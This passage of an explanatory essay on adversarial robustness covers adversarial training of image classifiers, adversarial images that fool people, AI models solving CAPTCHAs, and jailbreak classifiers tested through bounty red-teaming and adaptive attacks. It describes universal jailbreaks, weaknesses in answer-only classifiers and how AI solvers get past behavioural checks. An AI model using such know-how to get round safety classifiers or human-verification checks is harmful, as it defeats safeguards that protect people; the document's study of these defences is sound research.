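min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its label, L for the loss and S for the set of allowed changes δ. E is the average over ordinary images. The attacker chooses δ to maximize the loss (the inner maximum), and the developer chooses θ to minimize the average of that maximum (the outer minimum). If the developer could bring this average close to zero, hardly any image would have an allowed change that fools the network.

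Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, the many-step version of the gradient attack. The "projection" pulls the image back inside the limit after each step. For CIFAR-10, the training program now commonly starts from a random change within the limit of eight brightness levels per pixel value and takes ten steps of two levels each. It then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the resulting image, using the original label.

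Nobody looks at the altered image before that adjustment, so the method assumes that the human label stays correct for every change within the limit (premise 4).

The search could also miss the worst change. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs found different changes with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, though they could not rule out rare, isolated exceptions. Their MNIST network stayed above 89% accuracy under their strongest attacks, and their CIFAR-10 network reached 46%. They also found that a network must be considerably larger to be robust than to be accurate on ordinary images.

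Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, use an approximation to explain what the method does to a network. If no pixel value may move by more than a small amount ε, the highest loss near an image x is roughly

L(x) + ε × (the sum of the absolute values of the gradient).

Ordinary training lowers only the first term. The second is large when thousands of pixel values each have a little influence, which is how tiny changes added up to a wrong answer in the earlier example with 3,072 values. Adversarial training penalises this, so the network has to use patterns that are harder to reverse. In one of their illustrations, an attack pushes a picture of a bird towards the label "ship". The picture still looks like a noisy bird when they compute the change on an ordinary network, but it gradually starts to look like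 a ship when they compute it on an adversarially trained one.

The formula includes only the changes in S, so a network trained against small changes to each pixel is not trained on other kinds of change. This is why a line drawn across a digit could defeat such a classifier. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes a broader test called MultiRobustBench, which evaluated 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. In the worst case across the attacks, the models did worse than random guessing.

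### Cost and current records

Each of the ten attack steps requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), this makes a training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Adversarial training also needs more data and larger networks, so the total computation increases by much more than a factor of nine.

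Robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared the networks on RobustBench, the standard leaderboard for robust image classifiers, with ordinary networks of the same design. The robust ones scored an average of 8.5 percentage points lower on ImageNet and 7.9 points lower on CIFAR-10, where the average includes only networks with an exact match.

The table gives the RobustBench leaderboard's records as Bunzel reported them in July 2026. RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks.

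| Images and limit on the change | Record robust accuracy | Same network, unaltered images | Best ordinary network, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories), ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these records had stood for about two years. Before that, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slowly, from 46% to 75% over seven years, and the 46% was measured against a weaker set of attacks.

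### What more computing would buy

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether CIFAR-10 remains unsolved only because nobody has used enough computing power. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million images. CIFAR-10 has far fewer photographs than that, so they made more images with image generators. They measured the quality of the generated images by FID, a score that is lower when the images are statistically closer to real ones.

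They then fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a network's loss from the resources used to train it. One of them is

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that they estimated from the training runs. A larger network reduces the first term and more data reduces the second. E is the loss that remains however large both become. Poorer generated images raise both B and E, so unlimited bad data has a worse limit than unlimited good data.

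The fitted laws suggested that the previous record holder was too large for its training budget. With the same budget, a network less than a third of its size, trained on more images, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with the larger network's 70.69%. With a bigger budget, Bartoldson and colleagues set a new record of 73.71% by training a network on 300 million different generated images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

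The long-range prediction is that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with perfect generated images. Getting close to 90% would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available in 2024.

This forecast extends the curve about a billionfold beyond the largest training run and covers one family of network trained in one way. A better method could follow a different curve. The current CIFAR-10 record already comes partly from MeanSparse, a modification applied after training to a network of the same design as the one that scored 73.71%. But the forecast is good evidence against the idea that the existing method only needs more compute.

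### Pictures that the attack had spoiled

A ceiling of 90% would be strange if people could recognize every altered image. To test whether they could, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network got wrong under attack. Three members of the research team classified the altered versions, marking each answer as high or low confidence, and later did the same for the originals. GPT-4 served as a fourth rater for the altered images.

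The people classified about 64% of the altered images correctly on average, and GPT-4 classified about 44% correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also have been right about the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly. Under that assumption, average human accuracy on the whole test set is 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

An altered image counted as valid if at least one of the four raters identified the original category with high confidence, or if two of them got it right. The other 727 were invalid because the attack had spoiled the picture. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. For example, a picture labelled "horse" no longer looked like one. The rest didn't clearly show anything.

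People may be less robust than 90.46% suggests, because the attack was aimed at the network and not at them. An attacker who could compute changes against human vision might make people misread many of the other 7,371 pictures too. But the attack did not cause all of the human errors. CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny, and people's accuracy was 25% lower on the altered versions than on the originals, so they must have misread between 11% and 15% of the originals, depending on whether the 25% is a difference in percentage points or a proportion. Those errors could account for three or four of the 9.5 points that people lost. There were also only three raters, so the close match between human accuracy and the predicted ceiling may be partly a coincidence.

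The evidence that spoiled pictures exist is stronger than the evidence for their exact number. The standard score keeps each image's original label after the image is altered, so a classifier that agreed with people about every altered image would still score below 100%. Some of the remaining gap on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from the failure of premise 4 rather than from the network.

Invalid images do not explain most of the gap between the network and people. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 invalid images, their network's robust accuracy rose to 79.49%, while the human average rose to 96.46%. Removing them favors the human figure, since an image counted as valid largely because people had read it correctly. Even so, the network misclassified all 1,902 valid images that remained from the original 2,629, and people could read most of them.

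### Attacks aimed at people

Researchers can't compute the gradient of a person's answer with respect to the pixels, so they compute image changes on networks and test whether those changes transfer to people, as they do to other networks.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tried this with 38 people. They computed each change on ten networks together to make it more likely to transfer, and blurred the networks' input to imitate the eye's weaker resolution away from the centre of view. The changes were noticeable, shifting each pixel value by up to 32 brightness levels. Each image appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by rapid random patterns to interrupt further processing. People then chose between two categories, such as cat and dog.

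Any visible disturbance might make a picture harder to recognise, so Elsayed and colleagues also showed people images with the same change flipped upside down. The flipped change has practically the same statistics as the original but no longer lines up with the picture, and it altered the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. The table gives the number of people who did worse on the attacked images than on each kind of comparison image.

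| Categories | Worse than on unaltered images | Worse than with the upside-down change |
|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 29 of 35 people | 22 of 35 people |
| Spider or snake | 19 of 24 people | 16 of 24 people |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 21 of 32 people | 23 of 32 people |

Across all trials, the difference from the upside-down control was significant for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). In another test, people had to choose between two categories for a picture that belonged to neither, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the category the attacker had targeted more often than chance in all three image groups.

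These effects are modest, and they mostly disappear when people have time to look. They count as errors because people who aren't rushed still give the original label. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. The brain's feedback connections, which need time to work, may make people more robust. Or people may still be vulnerable to other changes, which an attacker can't find using networks without such connections.

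In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found much larger effects by computing the image changes on adversarially trained networks. They recruited 119 people online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds with no disruptive pattern afterwards, and people chose among nine kinds of animal. The changes had an ℓ2 size of up to 30 on photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Two unrelated ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130.

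The network that guided the image changes most effectively had been trained against changes of size 3. Its changes of size 30, when aimed at any wrong answer, stopped people from giving the original category about 90% of the time. When the changes were aimed at one particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for random guessing. The method also worked on photographs from the internet and social media, with a success rate of 55%.

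Several controls show that the direction of the change matters, not just its size. Changes of the same size that Gaziv and colleagues computed on an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Blending in part of a real photograph from the target category did no better than leaving the picture alone. Gaziv and colleagues chose 30 as the upper limit because people's answers are stable under random changes up to that size. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial training, reports from their supplementary data that random changes of size 30 did not affect people's judgements at all.

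Longer viewing didn't help much either, as the results were largely the same for exposures between 100 and 800 milliseconds. This favours the second explanation from Elsayed and colleagues, that people had seemed resistant to adversarial images partly because the earlier networks were poor models of human vision.

It is less clear that people made mistakes in this experiment. A change of size 30, spread evenly, moves each pixel value by about 20 of the 256 brightness levels, and the attack uses this to draw features of the new animal. If a dog now looks like a bird, "bird" may be the right answer, as with the parachute added to a photograph. People are not robust to changes of size 30 under the fixed-label definition. The re-evaluated definition uses their own judgement as the standard, so they can hardly be wrong under it.

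People were still more robust than the networks. Changes typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as a second robust network of the same kind. People also seem fairly safe within the usual limits, since the ImageNet limit of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 size of at most about 6, and the targeted changes had to reach 9 before people chose the target category more than 10% of the time. Premise 1 therefore still holds for the small changes studied in most research, though these experiments can only show how robust people are to changes that can be found using networks.

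### A defence inspired by biology

If human vision is more robust, imitating it might take less computation than adversarial training. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed such a defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). Their network receives several copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise and small shifts, loosely imitating how the eye receives a slightly different view each time it moves. It also makes a separate prediction from each of several internal layers and combines these predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which is meant to stop any one layer from dominating. They reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. The CIFAR-100 figure would have beaten the current record.

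Adversarial changes computed on this network also looked meaningful to people. An attack that started from a blank image and targeted the label "cat" produced an image with cat-like features. Many robust networks have this property, so this seemed to be independent evidence that the defence worked.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the network from its developers' public code and designed an adaptive attack. They suspected gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the errors the gradient would otherwise help find. The random noise made the loss vary between runs, and CrossMax also hid the useful gradient direction. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images as they dealt with each obstacle in turn.

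| Attack, within ℓ∞ 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same attack, computed on a copy with a simple average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging the gradient over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also using more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

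Fort discovered that a bug in the first version of this re-test let the changes grow to as much as ten times the permitted size. The table comes from the corrected version, which doesn't cover the larger networks behind some of the original claims because their developers had not released them. But the drop from 62% to 11% is far too large to be sampling error, even with only 100 images, and the attack used only known techniques.

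AutoAttack had therefore overstated robust accuracy by about 50 percentage points on CIFAR-10. The result also limits what we can infer from the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues. If changes that fool a network look meaningful to people, the network has learned something that people use, but it may still make many other errors that an attacker can exploit.

### Whether the gap closes with scale

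*Ironing Out the Squiggles* suggests that because attacks on robust networks also work on people, better and perhaps more expensive training could eventually remove adversarial examples. This bears on a 2018 dispute over whether enough capacity would remove them. The steady rise of the CIFAR-10 record is consistent with the essay's conclusion. A commenter on the essay argues instead that adversarial training only treats symptoms, by making a network rely less on particular features.

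Reznik and colleagues provide the most direct test of the two views. They searched for images on which two classifiers disagree, using four of the most robust ImageNet networks and an image generator. The search produced 1,008 pictures, each with its own pair of competing categories, such as lion and race car. The pictures didn't have to be close to any photograph, so they could lie outside the region that adversarial training covers. Sixty people then chose between the two categories with no time limit, with ten people judging each picture.

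People mostly agreed with one another, and the majority answer of nine people predicted the tenth person's choice at least 85% of the time. Each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. Even on pictures where all ten people agreed, the networks matched their choice only about half the time.

The two networks in a pair always gave opposite answers, so their scores had to average exactly 50%. If one of the four networks had classified images much as people do, it could still have scored about 86%, while its rivals scored well below 50%. The result therefore shows that none of the four stood out as human-like.

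Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem in a further test by showing the pictures to 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making them. These networks agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The networks' robust accuracy on the standard test was not significantly related to how often they agreed with people, although 17 networks are too few to rule out a weak relationship.

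Optimism is reasonable for small changes to pixels, because adversarial training has made networks more robust to them and brought the networks' features closer to those people use. But the gains are unreliable beyond the limit used in training, which an attacker is free to exceed. Even within that limit, human-level performance is far out of reach for the present method, according to the scaling laws.

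More of the same training may therefore do little to reduce the disagreements that Reznik and colleagues found. They suggest trying generative classifiers, which learn what images of each category look like as well as how to tell the categories apart. Such classifiers predicted human answers better than standard ones in earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but nobody has yet shown that they do so on ImageNet.

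## CAPTCHAs: tests built on what people can read and machines cannot

In the cases so far, the defender runs the classifier and the attacker looks for inputs it misclassifies. CAPTCHAs reverse these roles. A website makes inputs that people can read and machines should misread, and the attacker runs a classifier to answer as a person would. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart".

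A CAPTCHA protects a site only while people can solve its puzzles reliably and no machine that an attacker can afford can do the same. The designer can use any distortion that leaves the answer clear to people, so a working CAPTCHA is a kind of adversarial example aimed at every solver at once. But the designer has to move first. Once a puzzle is in use, attackers can collect examples, pay people to label them and train a solver on them.

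### From distorted words to mouse movements

The first CAPTCHAs showed distorted words, which people could read and the text-recognition software of the time could not. According to Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, designers switched to grids of photographs after neural networks learned to read the words, and asked visitors to pick out a certain kind of object. When networks learned to do that too, designers turned to small logic puzzles, such as rotating an object or matching icons. Many CAPTCHAs now also check for signs of human behaviour while the visitor solves the puzzle, according to Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CaptchaAgent*.

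In *MCA-Bench*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested people and a machine on designs from all of these stages. The machine was an open model with about 7 billion weights, which they trained separately for each of 20 puzzle types.

| Puzzle | People | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted words | 84% | 98.5% |
| Choosing pictures in a 3 × 3 grid | 88% | 96% |
| Sliding a block into a gap | 74% | 36% |
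| Swapping the pieces of a 3 × 3 jigsaw | 80.5% | 1.5% |

These are 2025 results for older designs, so they don't show how well each one worked when it was new. The model outscored people on the first two puzzles, so making the test stricter would probably shut out more people than machines. Some distorted text was harder for the model. On classic CAPTCHAs made of separate characters, it scored 32% and people scored 92%. Larger models have less trouble. Song, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *HLL* that four commercial models transcribed all of their text CAPTCHAs correctly.

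The sliding block was harder for the model partly because Wu and colleagues scored the smoothness, speed and duration of the movement as well as the block's final position. Song and colleagues measured the effect of such behavioural checks by running eight puzzle types twice. The first run required only a correct final answer. The second also required a record of clicks and drags consistent with somebody really solving the puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, GPT-5.4's from 65.8% to 26.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 71.3% to 45.0%. On the slider alone, Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell from 98% to 10%.

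Their rules are only a stand-in for the checks that real services use. A machine can also learn the patterns of human movement, and in earlier work, programs trained with reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) got past some behavioural checks.

### How long new puzzles last

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, tested seven multimodal models on 378 CAPTCHA puzzles of 18 types. On average, the models solved 42.3% with the instructions given to human visitors and 43.4% with instructions written for models. GPT-5 did best, at 60.7%. The models averaged below 20% on six types with either kind of instruction, and Wang and colleagues initially proposed these types as candidates for robust CAPTCHAs.

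Nine months later, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) published *CaptchaArena*, which tested several commercial and open models on new puzzles of the same six types. They also tested a small model they had trained on thousands of puzzles.

| Puzzle type | GPT-5, 2025 | Best model, September 2026 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a rotation | 0% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Click icons in a given order | 10% | 93.2% | 97.5% |
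| Put a dot at the end of a path | 15% | 88.5% | 100% |
| Click the largest region | 20% | 60.6% | 97.5% |
| Add up the dice | 0% | 22.5% | 83% |
| Select every square containing an object | 30% | 12.5% | 73.5% |

The two tests used different puzzles and different ways of submitting answers, so small differences between their results mean little. Still, within a year, three of the six types had mostly stopped telling people from machines, and a fourth had become much less effective. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, beat the dot puzzle. The small trained model scored best on rotation, clicking order and regions. Across all 20 types in the collection, training raised that model's success rate from 11.4% to 71.7%, compared with 94.1% for people. Some of this gain was unrelated to vision, because before training the model submitted an answer in only about a fifth of its attempts.

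Liu and colleagues designed 27 new puzzle types to be easy for people and hard for models. They kept a type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of a trial set and people solved more than 90%. On the finished test, people scored 98.8% and the best of six models, GPT-5.2, scored 5.9%. About seven months later, a model that specialises in operating computers scored 54.5% on 15 of the 27 types (*UI-Venus-2 Technical Report*, 2026). The best general-purpose model in the same comparison scored 20.4%. Even if the specialised model had failed every puzzle of the other 12 types, its average across all 27 would have been about 30%.

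The newest test, from November, is *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), a set of 125 puzzles that require spatial understanding and a series of actions, such as moving a sofa around the corner of a corridor. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1% of them. The human solvers, three of the paper's authors who had not helped build the puzzles, solved 94.1%. GPT-6 Astra solved 83.2% at its highest reasoning setting, which was tested on only one version of each puzzle.

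Some simple designs have done better. Chong (2026), in *Perceptual Gaps*, drew strings of 7 to 15 letters and digits as large shapes made of ordinary keyboard characters. None of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, read any of the 500 strings correctly. Chong says most people can read them, but leaves open whether the models' weakness will last.

### Why a mediocre solver is good enough

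A solver doesn't need to match people to be useful to an attacker, because it can try again. Suppose it passes each new puzzle with probability p, and its results on different puzzles are independent. The probability that it passes at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A solver that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of passing within five tries. On average, it needs 3.3 tries per success.

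To keep the chance of a pass within five tries below 1%, a designer would have to hold the solver's success rate to about 0.2%. This is hard to check, because a solver with a true success rate of 0.2% would fail all of Chong's 500 strings about 37% of the time. Limiting the number of tries also does little if the attacker can come back with a new address or account. At a success rate of 5.9%, 10,000 attempts would produce about 590 passes.

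A filter can need much higher average-case accuracy than a CAPTCHA solver, for which 30% can be enough. Even a filter that stops each harmful input with probability 0.99 has only a 37% chance of stopping all of 100 independent attempts.

The formula holds only if the tries are independent. Zhang and colleagues tested their model before its final stage of training, giving it five tries at each puzzle. It solved 70.5% on a single try and 86.0% within five. The formula gives 99.8% for five tries, but the model fell far short of that because it failed some puzzles nearly every time. An attacker who gets a new puzzle after each failure avoids much of this problem, unless the site uses only the hardest types.

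Wang and colleagues also tested whether a solver can learn from its failures during a visit. GPT-5 kept a record of its earlier attempts, and its only feedback was whether each had passed. On nine hard puzzle types, it passed within three tries 24.4% of the time, compared with the 21.0% the formula predicted. With only five rounds per type, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs were right 80% to 90% of the time and charged roughly 0.5 to 2 US cents per puzzle. An attacker willing to pay that can get past any puzzle people can solve, as the spammers who passed their puzzles to people had already shown, so a CAPTCHA can only make each attempt cost money. Machines weren't always cheaper than people in 2025, when each success with GPT-5 on the easier types cost up to 10 cents. Liu and colleagues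 put the cost of running GPT-5.2 on their new puzzles at about $3,122, with a success rate of 5.9%.

### Changes aimed at particular solvers

Designers have also tried adding the kind of pixel changes that fool image classifiers. Sun and colleagues describe this as another attempt to restore the gap between people and learned solvers, and Song and colleagues cite two studies of the idea, from 2020 and 2021. The designer doesn't know which solver an attacker will use, so changes that fool the designer's own networks must also fool the attacker's. Recent attacks on commercial chatbots suggest that this could work against an off-the-shelf model.

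Altering the pictures would probably work less well against an attacker who responds. The attacker can buy correct labels for the altered pictures at a few cents each and train a solver on them. The solver might still make many mistakes. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier is right on only about 75% of pictures under attack, which would be poor for a filter, but a solver with that success rate on single-picture puzzles would pass within two tries 94% of the time. Designers can make this harder by requiring several correct answers per puzzle. With nine required, and independent errors, the same solver would pass 8% of the time on one try and 33% within five. CAPTCHA pictures are not CIFAR-10 photographs, so these figures only illustrate how much the puzzle's format matters.

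Wang and colleagues preferred to change the task, partly because noisy pictures are tiring to look at. They took a puzzle that asks visitors to choose the picture of a certain animal, and asked them to click on each of the animal's visible eyes instead. Each click had to land within 15 pixels of the target. The success rates of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 fell from over 95% to 0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from over 90% to 0%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 23.3% of the puzzles, and Qwen3-VL solved 20%. By the retry formula, a 23.3% success rate gives a 73% chance of passing within five tries, so an attacker could get past the test by switching models.

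The redesign relied on models being bad at clicking an exact spot. GPT-5.4's 88.5% on the dot puzzle suggests this weakness was already disappearing less than a year later.

### Known puzzles and new ones

Machines have caught up with one CAPTCHA design after another once they could train on it. This is good evidence for part of premise 2, that a machine can learn, with reasonable resources, a task that people do reliably. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), training on seven kinds of puzzle raised an open model's success rate from 39.3% to 84.2%. But this is average-case accuracy on a known distribution. The solver trained on kinds of puzzle the designer had already chosen, whereas a robust classifier has to handle inputs that an attacker chooses after it is trained.

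Models trained to solve CAPTCHAs do much worse on puzzles that designers chose without regard to what the models were trained on. The model that reached 84.2% solved 1.6% of the puzzles by Ding and colleagues. The small model by Zhang and colleagues fell from 71.7% on the puzzle types it was trained on to 20.0% on a separate collection of 26 types based on real websites. These comparisons make the solvers look less robust than they are, because the new puzzles often need different skills and small models tend to do badly on them with or without CAPTCHA training.

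Song and colleagues made a fairer comparison by keeping the type of puzzle the same and making it harder, for example with tighter tolerances or more confusing alternatives. On the five types that had harder versions, average scores fell from 97.8% to 62.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79.2% to 37.0% for GPT-5.4. Claude's high score on the standard puzzles was therefore a poor guide to its performance on harder versions of the same task.

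Some evidence points the other way. When Ding and colleagues trained a small model on their spatial puzzles, it also improved on ordinary CAPTCHAs, from 56.4% to 73.6% on one collection and from 26.9% to 36.9% on another. GPT-6 Astra's 74.1% is more impressive because the model is general-purpose and the puzzles were new. Broad training seems to prepare a model for many puzzles that don't exist yet.

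However, Ding and colleagues did not select their puzzles for being hard for GPT-6 Astra. Liu and colleagues selected theirs for defeating one model, Gemini 3 Flash, which is a crude version of the search an attacker would run against a filter. The other five models they tested also failed at least 94% of the time.

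## Jailbreak classifiers under sustained expert attack

AI companies train their chatbots to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer anyway. Some companies therefore add a jailbreak classifier, a separate model that reads requests, answers or both, and blocks those it judges harmful. As in spam filtering, the defender runs the classifier.

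The main worry is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past the safeguards on most harmful requests in a domain. Making a weapon takes many steps, and somebody without training would need reliable answers about nearly all of them, so an occasional lucky answer would help them much less than a universal jailbreak would.

Chatbots that judge plainly worded requests much as people do can still fail badly under attack. Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI found in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that leading models refused nearly all harmful requests made without a jailbreak. Under the right attack, two of the four main models they tested helped with more than three-quarters of the requests in at least one domain. This is the same failure of premise 3 as in the earlier cases, and jailbreak classifiers are an attempt to fix it.

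### Rules, synthetic examples and a threshold

Anthropic calls its version Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how they build them:

1. They write a "constitution", which lists harmful and harmless kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry.
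2. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers that cover both lists. It writes each example to order as harmful or harmless, so it also supplies the label.
3. Programs translate and rephrase the examples, and rewrite some of them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also writes new attacks based on descriptions of old ones.
4. The developers train one language model to classify requests and another to classify answers, using these examples and a large stock of harmless text.
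5. They choose the score at which each classifier blocks.

The labels reflect human judgement indirectly, since people write the rules but a model applies them. The training data also goes well beyond typical inputs. It includes attacks, as in adversarial training, although most of them come from known techniques rather than a search against the current classifier.

After each token the chatbot writes, the answer classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the chatbot if the estimate is above the threshold.

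A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most attacks in a test collection without refusing too much ordinary conversation. For example, refusals could rise by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Developers can measure such false positives accurately by sampling, because ordinary users aren't trying to cause them, but they can't sample the attacks that people will invent after release.

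### A bounty programme and a public demonstration

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by red-teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half the relevant detail that an unguarded model would give. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

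None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Even with all of their reports combined, the best participant got six answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. One report had seemed to succeed completely, but it exploited a bug in how the classifier was connected to the chatbot.

However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so this result is weak evidence of how a usable system would perform.

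An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, was much more practical. Its refusal rate on ordinary conversations was 0.38 percentage points higher than that of Claude without classifiers, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000, and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated test, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, while Claude's own training blocked only 14%. No single technique in the test got answers to all ten questions.

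Those attacks were a fixed collection. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same research, describes a week in which the public could attack a system of this kind. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations with it, over about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the next two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

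The 4.4% success rate in the automated test had therefore been a poor guide to whether determined people would find a successful attack. AutoAttack had been similarly misleading about one of the image classifiers. The problem is widespread. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the 12 were near zero.

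The demonstration was easier for attackers than real life in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in practice it could investigate users who kept triggering them and retrain on attacks that got through. On the other hand, the top prize was $20,000, and some real attackers could spend far more.

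### Reading the question and the answer together

The answer classifier in the 2025 system saw only the answer, even though an answer's meaning can depend on the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could exploit this. The researchers replaced the system's two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. This worked better but used about 50% more compute, so they then looked for ways to reduce the compute it needed.

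Their next system was a cascade in which a small classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger classifier, which decides what to block. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the small classifier because it never blocks anything itself.

The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. As the chatbot writes, it computes thousands of internal numbers for each token, and the probe's score is a weighted sum of them. The probe adds almost no computation because the chatbot has already produced these numbers. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines their two scores. Combining them helps because the two tend to make different mistakes, which is also why a majority vote helps in Montasser's proof about robust learning.

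Training the probe raises a difficulty, because each label applies to a whole exchange but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose that two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them goes on to say something harmful. Ordinary training would push the estimated probability of harm during that paragraph towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each position t by

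w_t = exp(z_t) / (the sum of exp(z) over all positions),

where z is the probe's score, averaged over the last 16 tokens. A position with a score of −4 then counts only about 1/400 as much as one with a score of 2. The probe can treat the shared paragraph as harmless at almost no cost, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation is expensive.

Cunningham and colleagues ran a bounty programme for each system, with eight target questions and top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it drew answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of the eight questions.

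| System | Serious failures | Test queries | Failures per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

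The final system flagged about one in 2,000 requests during a month of real traffic. In an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

The reduction in compute is large and easy to verify, but refusals fell by less than the main comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from a year earlier, though their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%.

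The improvement in robustness is likely but far from certain, because the counts are so small. If the oldest and newest systems were equally vulnerable, there would still be about a 15% chance that the newest had at most one of their 14 combined serious failures. The newest system also faced the fewest queries, at 198,000. On the oldest system, participants found four universal jailbreaks, meaning ones that answered all eight questions, or one for every 174,000 queries. At that rate, the oldest system would have had about a one in three chance of getting through 198,000 queries without a universal jailbreak. The questions and prizes also changed between programmes, which makes the comparison less exact.

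### Why failures per query are not a guarantee

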